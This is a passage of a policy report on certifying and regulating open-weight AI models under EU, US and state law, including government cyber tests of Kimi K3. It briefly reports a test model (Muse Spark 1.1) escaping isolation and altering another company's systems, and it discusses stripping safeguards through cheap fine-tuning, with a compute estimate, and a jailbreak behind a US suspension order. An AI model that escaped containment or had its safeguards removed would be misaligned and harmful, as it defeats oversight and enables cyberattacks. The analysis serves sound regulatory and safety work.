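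The representative checks that the developer has drawn up its documentation and met its other duties, and answers the authorities' questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and explain why to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules (*Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*). This gives it some of a certifier's leverage, but the developer chooses and pays the representative, which can do its job without running the model.

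### Evaluation without a certificate

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to document the results. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The cybersecurity duty loses most of its purpose when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them.

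The developer runs or commissions the tests and decides whether the results justify a release, without needing the Commission's approval. The process does not produce a certificate. In Carnahan and Phelps's terms, the system resembles a manufacturer's declaration that a regulator can check later.

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. The Code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter comes closer to a tamper-resistance rule than anything in the Act itself, because developers who follow it should use safeguards that are robust enough to withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how they plan to release the model.

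A developer that publishes weights should therefore need stronger safeguards than one that keeps them on its servers. But the Code doesn't set an attacker's budget or a pass mark, so one developer could test Model H against ten training steps, another could test it against ten thousand, and both could claim to have followed the Code. If the standard is read strictly, perhaps no current open-weight model can meet it. Every model in the comparison by Hossain and colleagues failed badly under its worst attack, although those models were far too small to fall under Article 55.

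The Code also calls for outside evaluators to test many systemic-risk models, but these evaluators do not certify the models. The European Commission acknowledges that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. It says the AI Office may work out a common approach. That approach would have to include an agreed attack budget before anyone could compare results for open-weight models.

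A developer that does not sign the Code has to show compliance in another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can try to avoid all these duties by keeping its model off the EU market. The Chinese company Tencent has done this with several of its Hunyuan models. Its licence for Hunyuan-A13B, released in June 2025, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and forbids using the model there. Tencent sets the terms for each release separately, so they may differ between Hunyuan models.

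Suppose a firm in Singapore builds Model H into accounting software that it sells in France. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Hangzhou company would ordinarily be the provider of the model. But if the Hangzhou company has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products, the Singaporean firm becomes the provider instead.

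These obligations would be a heavy burden for a software company. The company would have to summarise training data it has never seen and, because Model H is above the threshold, evaluate and reduce the model's systemic risks. Even with a smaller model, it could not claim the open-source exemption, because a licence that bans use in 27 countries does not meet the Commission's criteria for open source. It would also be breaching the licence. For these reasons, a well-advised company would choose another model.

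The exclusion has this effect only if it is complete. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family withheld rights from individuals and companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products containing the models. Under the guidelines, Meta would probably still be the provider if such a product went on sale in the EU.

The guidelines do not settle whether a licence clause excluding the EU is enough when anyone there can still download the model. A court might accept the clause alone, or it might expect the developer to block European IP addresses as well. Blocking would be easy to get around, but it would show that the developer intended to exclude the EU.

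This is a poor outcome for safety. Tencent's clause keeps careful companies from using the model and may relieve Tencent of its duties, but it does little to stop attackers, because breaching copyright won't deter them.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Berlin firm that fine-tunes Model H might also become a provider, but only if its changes are large. The European Commission suggests a threshold of one third of the computation that went into the original model. For Model H, the threshold is about 4.8 × 10^24 operations. A modifier that doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

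Removing safeguards takes far less. Suppose an attacker runs 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Model H, with 64 examples of 2,000 tokens in each step. That makes 128 million tokens, and with 60 billion parameters in use per token the computation is

6 × (60 × 10^9) × (128 × 10^6) ≈ 4.6 × 10^19 operations,

or about one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. This is the gap that Gomes identified, and no realistic attack on the safeguards would come near to closing it.

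However, the threshold is only a guide to whether a change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A version of Model H that helps with any cyberattack arguably presents a very different systemic risk from the original, so the Commission could treat whoever published it as a provider. To do so, it would first have to find that person, and it would have to depart from its own threshold.

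The Commission's reason for the threshold is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This implies that a developer can foresee the effects of small ones. Removing safeguards with little compute is among the most predictable modifications to an open-weight model, so the Hangzhou company, which is easier to find than downstream modifiers, should have to include it in its own risk assessment under Article 55. The guidelines do not state this conclusion, but it fits both their reasoning and the Code's reference to fine-tuning attacks.

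The Berlin firm must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI if it offers them a chatbot. If it crossed the threshold, its duties on documentation, copyright and training data would cover only its modification, but it would also have to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55 because Model H has systemic risk.

### Foreign assessors under Article 39

The Act does require certificates for some high-risk AI systems. This category, which has stricter rules, includes some systems used in hiring or medical devices. The certificates come from a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, an assessor from outside the EU can do the same work if its country has an agreement with the EU. The assessor must meet the requirements for European bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

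This is mutual recognition of certificates, not just of test reports. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39 Conformity Assessment Bodies of Third Countries* links it to the EU's commitments under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The EU has mutual recognition agreements for certain goods with the United States, Japan and a few other countries, but not with China. Without a new treaty, a laboratory in Shanghai therefore could not certify the AI in a medical device for Europe.

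Article 39 has no equivalent for general-purpose models. It belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, and the chapter on general-purpose models does not provide for certificates that a foreign body could issue.

Foreign test results can still reach the Commission in less formal ways. A developer may include a foreign laboratory's report in its documentation. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) requires these experts to be independent of AI providers and able to protect confidential information. Its selection criteria do not mention nationality, so a British or Japanese evaluator could presumably qualify. In each case the Commission would accept the evidence but make the decision itself, which is the shallowest kind of recognition.

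Once the EU adopts harmonised standards for general-purpose models, developers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the AI Act. If those standards included an international test of tamper resistance, several governments could use the same results, even without an agreement to recognise each other's certificates.

### Powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalls (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

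The implementing act lets the Commission request access for evaluators to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests. In urgent cases, the Commission can stop a company from offering a model in the EU before opening formal proceedings, if there is a serious risk and the company appears to have broken the AI Act.

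Because Model H's weights are open, the AI Office can download the model and try to strip its safeguards without asking the developer. It would need cooperation only for things the developer has not published, such as training records or the filters on the developer's own chatbot.

Staffing may limit evaluation more than access does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has been hiring, but thoroughly attacking one very large model takes specialised engineers and a lot of computing power. The unit also has to deal with the closed models behind the summer's incidents.

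The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with developers as the AI Office's first choice and formal powers as the option when dialogue is not enough. As of early December, the Commission is not known to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these rules.

### The first requests, and the Chinese developers

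The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes them as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Mätzler's company represents foreign AI providers in the EU, so it has an interest in stressing the burden but also sees such cases at first hand. The AI Office expected providers to have already appointed a representative, and to have signed the Code or met the requirements of its three chapters in another way. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models about Article 55.

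More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these developers had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security, outside evaluators' access and how they monitor use after release. The monitoring question is hard to answer for open-weight models because developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

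The Commission did not name the companies that received requests, so it is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer was among them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. At least one was probably Chinese, since there were more than 30 recipients and Chinese companies supply most of the capable open-weight models, although "Asia" could mean Japan or South Korea. The only recipients named in later reports are American. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their AI systems.

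No Chinese developer is known to have announced a representative for its general-purpose models. A representative has to show its written appointment only when the AI Office asks, so a developer could have one without the public knowing. Developers of open models below the threshold do not need one.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code of Practice included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no Chinese developer, and none is known to have signed since. This does not break any rule, because signing is optional.

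Some reports of Chinese companies refusing to sign are about a different document, the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content, which covers the labelling of deepfakes and other artificial material, not dangerous capabilities. More than 180 organisations had signed it by early August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Zhang found no Chinese model developer among them, and the only Chinese-backed signatory was the computer maker Lenovo.

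### Market access as leverage

The argument for EU leverage over Alibaba is that the company could lose contracts and face a large fine. Alibaba has a large cloud business, and Zhang reports that the German engineering company Siemens is building Qwen models into its product-management software. Alibaba's group revenue is about one trillion yuan a year, so a 3% fine could exceed €3 billion if the Commission calculated it on the whole group's revenue.

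The threat is weaker for a developer that earns little in Europe. If its turnover is below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, and the EU would struggle to collect even that from a company with no European assets. Such a developer can also exclude the EU from its licence, as Tencent did, or ignore the Commission.

DeepSeek's case in Italy shows how the second option might work. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, after it had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order covered DeepSeek's own service, but the weights stayed online, and anyone in Italy could run them without sending DeepSeek any data.

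A recall of Model H would meet the same obstacle. The Hangzhou company could delete its own uploads, but other people's copies would remain. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are aimed at providers, and the hosting site is not one. The guidelines contain no instruction for companies that have already downloaded a recalled model to stop using it.

A recall would still probably reduce the lawful commercial use of an open-weight model, which is where most of the developer's European income would come from. Siemens and most other large companies would probably stop selling software built on a model that the Commission had declared unsafe, since they answer to their own regulators and customers. European hosting companies might also drop the model. A recall would have much less influence over people who want the model for cyberattacks, and they are the reason tamper resistance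 matters.

The Commission has the most leverage before the weights are uploaded. If the Hangzhou company wants European customers, it has to notify the Commission of Model H early, and the Commission can then press for stronger safeguards while the weights are still private. This depends on the company valuing the European market more than a quick release, and on the AI Office having enough people to examine the model in time.

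Europe's interests also complicate a recall. Zhang attributes much of the European demand for Chinese models to the American order against Anthropic in June. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that month about relying on technology that another country could cut off overnight. Companies that share this concern choose open weights because nobody, including the Commission, can take them away.

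## United States controls on export, hosting, purchase and use

The United States can regulate the main distributors of open-weight models, but it has little power over the developers of most of the strongest ones, who are in China. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, is an American company, as are the largest cloud providers. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a developer to recall a model but has little power over the sites that distribute copies.

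No US law requires a certificate for open weights. An administration that wanted to require one would have to use an existing power, such as its control over exports or government purchases, or persuade Congress to create a new power.

### Why export law leaves published weights alone

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls, which cover technology and software as well as goods. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the controls once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. An American who downloads Model H and sends it to a colleague in Lagos therefore needs no licence. The exclusion might not cover a model like Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, because its licence does not apply in some countries, which arguably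 restricts further distribution.

US export controls generally don't cover published software and files, but there are two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, and so do files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The gun exception is a useful precedent because it controls published files based on what people can make with them. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for model weights that lack a certificate. It would bind Americans who send the weights abroad, but not a company that uploads its own model from Hangzhou to a Chinese site, because that company exports nothing from the United States.

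The Commerce Department came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It also covered such weights if a foreign company produced them abroad with chips subject to US export controls. A developer in Hangzhou that trained a very large closed model on Nvidia chips would have been subject to US export law, but could have avoided it by publishing the weights.

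The exemption for open models was generous. According to the National Law Review, it extended to models derived from open weights unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Stripping Model H's safeguards would take far less computation than either figure, just as it would fall far below the EU's threshold for modifiers. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced open-weight model. If someone had published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that level would no longer have needed a licence. This follows from the purpose of export controls, since withholding a closed model achieves little when an open one trained with as much computation is freely available.

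The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Commerce told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The department also issued guidance on the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models. The guidance covered the supply of chips and set no safety test for the models.

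### The order against two hosted models

The government has much more control over a model that stays on an American company's servers, as the order of 12 June 2026 showed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order to suspend access applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. When Anthropic shut down the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Americans lost access too.

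The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without the technique. The company had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but it also reported that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

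That record of testing did not prevent the order, because no law gave it any effect. A certificate from a foreign laboratory would be in the same position or a worse one, unless a statute specified how much weight Commerce must give it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that it should do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

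The government let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. They note that Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 a day later under the permissive MIT licence, advertising access without borders, and they read the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, which can therefore have affected only the timing and the advertising. Still, a customer in Berlin who had just lost Fable 5 could download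 GLM-5.2, and Commerce had no comparable way to withdraw it.

### Model hosts

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the government could still enforce a ban on dangerous open models. He reasons that people need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that all of these are subject to American law.

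If the US government allowed Hugging Face to list only certified models, the site could find exact copies of Model H by their hashes and remove them. To identify altered versions, it would have to rely on what uploaders disclose or compare weights for signs of common ancestry. The original would remain on Chinese sites that Americans can use, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Delisting could still change which models many American companies use. Much AI software fetches weights from Hugging Face automatically when a programmer types a model's name, and a company with a legal department is unlikely to use a file from an unknown mirror instead. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Delisting would do much less to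 stop an attacker, who needs only one copy of the weights.

The Commerce Department may already have the legal power to impose such a rule. Its programme for information and communications technology lets it prohibit transactions involving products from companies subject to a foreign adversary, and it counts China as one. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The department is not known to have used the power against an open-weight model.

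A host would probably object that a free file of weights is exempt as "information or informational materials" under the emergency-powers statute behind the programme. It would probably also claim that the First Amendment protects the weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The company in Hangzhou probably could not invoke the First Amendment, but Hugging Face and its American users could.

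### Cloud providers

A certificate requirement for cloud companies would be harder to avoid, because large models need a lot of hardware. Model H has 3 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter. That is more than eighteen 80-gigabyte AI chips can hold, and running the model takes additional memory. Most users would rent that hardware or pay a company to run the model.

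If Amazon offers Model H as a service, it chooses the model file and can check that file against a certificate. If Amazon rents a bare machine to a start-up, it normally does not know which model the start-up has loaded. A rule covering hosted models would therefore be fairly easy to enforce, but one covering rented machines would require cloud companies to inspect their customers' work.

Neither rule would apply to a server in Singapore or a company's own data centre, and smaller models can run on a single workstation. MacCarthy accepts that the real enforcement problem is facilities and customers outside US jurisdiction, and wants the US government to seek cooperation with China on this problem.

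Hosting companies can also reduce risk without a certificate. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* opposes most export controls on AI but holds that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. A company that runs Model H can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a customer, even after someone finds a new attack on the model's own safeguards.

### Federal purchasing and the House report

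The government has the clearest authority over its own purchases. It can make a certificate a condition of any contract without having to prove that an uncertified model is dangerous. Two congressional committees recommended a similar approach in November, but based it on a model's origin rather than its test performance.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairmen's five findings were that:

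- American companies already use the models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- Low cost, easy customisation and strong performance drive adoption, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models.
- China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on its technology.
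- The risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

The investigators' three examples include Airbnb and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

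The committees made 12 recommendations. They want to keep models developed in China out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). They also propose an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing a product's components, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Congress has not enacted these proposals. A milder bill that lawmakers advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

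A certificate could play a small part in the committees' plan. Bot Mutiny mentions a narrow waiver process for the federal ban, and a contractor seeking a waiver would presumably want test results to support its request. The contractor would also have to know which model it was using. Cursor's customers, for example, could not have checked Composer 2 against a certificate for Moonshot's model, because Anysphere had changed the weights and kept the modified version private.

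A federal ban would not affect Airbnb's customer service unless the company did government work. It could still influence the private market, since software companies that sell to agencies may not want to maintain a second version for other customers.

The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid carriers to remove under a $5 billion programme. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. That is much easier than replacing radio equipment on thousands of towers. The chairmen's point about tracing is more convincing, because a model can pass from one product to another under new names.

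Only part of their case concerns the safeguards that a tamper-resistance certificate would cover, but the evidence for that part is strong. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the newest open model from Zhipu (Z.ai) can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The foreword also cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks this autumn with an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

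Testing a model's weights cannot settle concerns about dependence on China, which are about trade and security. Hidden behaviour is a technical concern, but it needs a different test from the one for whether safeguards can be removed. Airbnb, for example, has no reason to strip Qwen's refusals, but it needs to know whether the original model behaves badly in normal use. Some researchers found that certain Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A model could have this fault even if its safeguards resisted every attempt to remove them.

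### Sanctions and the distillation dispute

The threat of sanctions arose from a dispute over copying. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale by training on its answers. He also said Moonshot had hidden its activity and used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said sanctions and Entity List designations could be "on the table" when distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property.

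The allegations widened in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA attributed industrial-scale distillation campaigns to six leading Chinese developers, according to Bot Mutiny.

An Entity List designation restricts what American companies may supply to the listed company, usually by requiring a licence. This limits the company's access to chips and software but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. Zhipu, which is already on the list, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in October.

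If the Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on a company, Americans generally could not do business with it. American firms could no longer pay it, and Hugging Face might have to close its account, though anyone outside the United States could upload the weights again. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Large American users could not lawfully sign one with a sanctioned company, but a small company using the free licence might notice little change.

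Neither measure has much to do with safety. Truth on the Market points out that the alleged wrongs were fraudulent access to a rival's service and the use of smuggled chips, and a developer could commit both while building a closed model. The article considers the trade argument against Chinese open weights more plausible. A certificate would not change who faces sanctions. Moonshot could still be sanctioned for distillation after passing a demanding test of tamper resistance, and a developer that trained an unsafe model honestly would face no sanctions.

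### Whether state laws reach a Chinese developer

Three states have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. None exempts a model because its weights are open. Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

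SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in the same developer's later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Neither definition mentions nationality or place of business.

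Model H falls below the computing threshold, which is the same as the one in China's draft. The model uses 60 billion parameters per token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. It would have needed about 280 trillion to reach the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount. Chinese developers tend to train efficient models with relatively little computation, which keeps them below a limit set with American laboratories in mind.

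Alibaba is the most likely exception. Its group revenue is far above $500 million, so it would become a large frontier developer as soon as it trained one model past the computing threshold. It does not appear to have published enough information to establish whether any Qwen model has passed it. Under California law, a smaller company that passed the computing threshold without meeting the revenue test would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents, but would not need a full safety framework.

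New York uses the same revenue threshold. Its large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

A fine could be hard to collect from a foreign developer. A state could plausibly sue Alibaba in the United States, where it has a cloud business and shares listed in New York, but DeepSeek has no comparable presence. An American court would ask whether the company had deliberately done business in the state, and a file on a public website is weak evidence of that.

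Illinois's law comes closest to outside certification. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Like a certifier, the auditor would be independent of the developer and would have to reach a conclusion about it.

But the audit examines a company, while a certificate for open weights has to identify a specific file and an attack budget. An auditor could find that a developer ran every test in its safety framework, even if none of those tests involved fine-tuning the model. Illinois could narrow this gap by requiring audits of open-weight developers to report how much training it took to remove the model's safeguards. An annual audit would also often come too late, after the weights had been published.

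### Should open models face the same review?

An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day federal cyber review of AI models before release. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may face export controls. The government has not published the framework, so *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists its coverage among the unknowns. Hess reported that American open-weight models are exempt, and MacCarthy believes the review does not cover Chinese ones either.

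MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models as a class would be a mistake, but wants them to meet the same risk requirements as closed ones.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. The closed version 1.1 reached the internet during a test in which it should have been isolated, and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt it from the tests that version 1.1 would face. An honest company could download version 1.2, leave its safeguards in place and have the same accident. Testing the unmodified model helps assess that risk, even if criminals might modify other copies.

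The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse. One objection is that people can strip an open model's safeguards, and MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can remove them from closed models as well. That is true, but customers usually fine-tune a closed model through its developer, which can inspect the training data and close the account. Nobody has that oversight when people fine-tune open weights. A review that ignored tampering would therefore overstate an open model's safety, and equal treatment would require an extra tampering test for open models.

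Opponents of restrictions mostly argue that they would not work in practice. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng as saying that a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the models. An article in Just Security similarly predicts that export controls on open models would be porous. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a form of release to suit it, an approach compatible with certification before publication.

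The burden on American users could be large. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. An executive at the software company Mozilla told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers choosing among many models, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. However, customers using Chinese models would have to switch if hosts could offer only certified models and Chinese developers did not apply for certification.

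American developers might lose as well. A second article in Just Security warns that shutting down open-weight work in the United States would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. A certificate requirement is milder than a shutdown, but it could have a similar effect if it applied only to models made in America, because Meta would have to wait for a laboratory to certify its models while Moonshot could publish immediately.

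MacCarthy's proposal avoids that imbalance inside the American market by applying the same requirements to domestic and foreign models. The imbalance would remain in Lagos, where both companies compete for users but US law covers only Meta. How much this matters depends on how demanding the test is. A few weeks of automated attacks would be a small disadvantage for a company that spends months training a model, but a strict pass mark, which perhaps no current open-weight model could reach, would amount to a ban on American releases.

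## Government tests of Chinese models by the US and UK institutes

There is no sign that Moonshot asked the American or British government to test Kimi K3, but institutes from both countries published results within a week of its launch. A government doesn't need an application from the developer to test a model that anyone can use.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the American tests, and UK AISI ran the British ones. CAISI published its reports on Chinese models under that name, but is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the title of its NIST mission page. Both institutes can publish their findings, but neither can forbid a model's release.

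### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They had tested the model on two kinds of hacking task.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model writes exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. K3 scored 32%, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking until then, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.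 K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The second task was an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which include stealing credentials, moving between machines and finally copying out data. A human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

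K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and K3's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, K3 would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and a certifier that required no completed attacks would then pass it by luck. The test was also easier than a real break-in, because the network had no active defenders and its builders had designed a route through it.

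The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters on the developer's servers, switched off. The scores therefore reflect what the models can do, and a member of the public would get less help from the American models than the institutes did. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the work, so for an attacker without special access, K3 was less far behind the American models than its scores imply.

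### What eleven days allowed

The institutes published their findings four days before Moonshot's deadline. Because the weights were not yet public, the institutes had to test a hosted version, whose set-up limited them to some of their cyber tests. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. Without the weights, they could not fine-tune K3 to see whether its few refusals survived. Any foreign authority would have the same difficulty. Without the developer's help, it can attack the weights only after release, when it is too late for the results to keep them private.

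Nobody outside China had a ready legal way to delay the release of K3's weights. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, six days after the deadline. The US government could have pressured Hugging Face, but not a Chinese hosting site. The Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot, although the registration duty was still almost three months away. Moonshot could also have waited, but TechInformed reported that it published the weights under a custom licence.

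The results did not clearly justify a delay. K3 was far behind the best American models, but it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network, and no rule set a limit on how much ability was acceptable.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. When it launched the model on 14 August, it said it would hold them back for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST also dates the weights to about two weeks after the launch, which was before China's registration duty began, although EconoTimes reported the release in October. The delay gave Z.ai time to work on the safeguards but did not produce a public outside assessment before the release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, roughly three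 weeks after the weights came out.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a longer period. Developers would share models with an American standards body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). A month would be enough for a serious attempt to strip a model's safeguards if the developer supplied the weights. Leading American companies have already agreed to submit models to the government before release, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. But a Chinese company is unlikely to send unpublished weights to a US government laboratory while Washington is threatening its industry with sanctions.

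### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2

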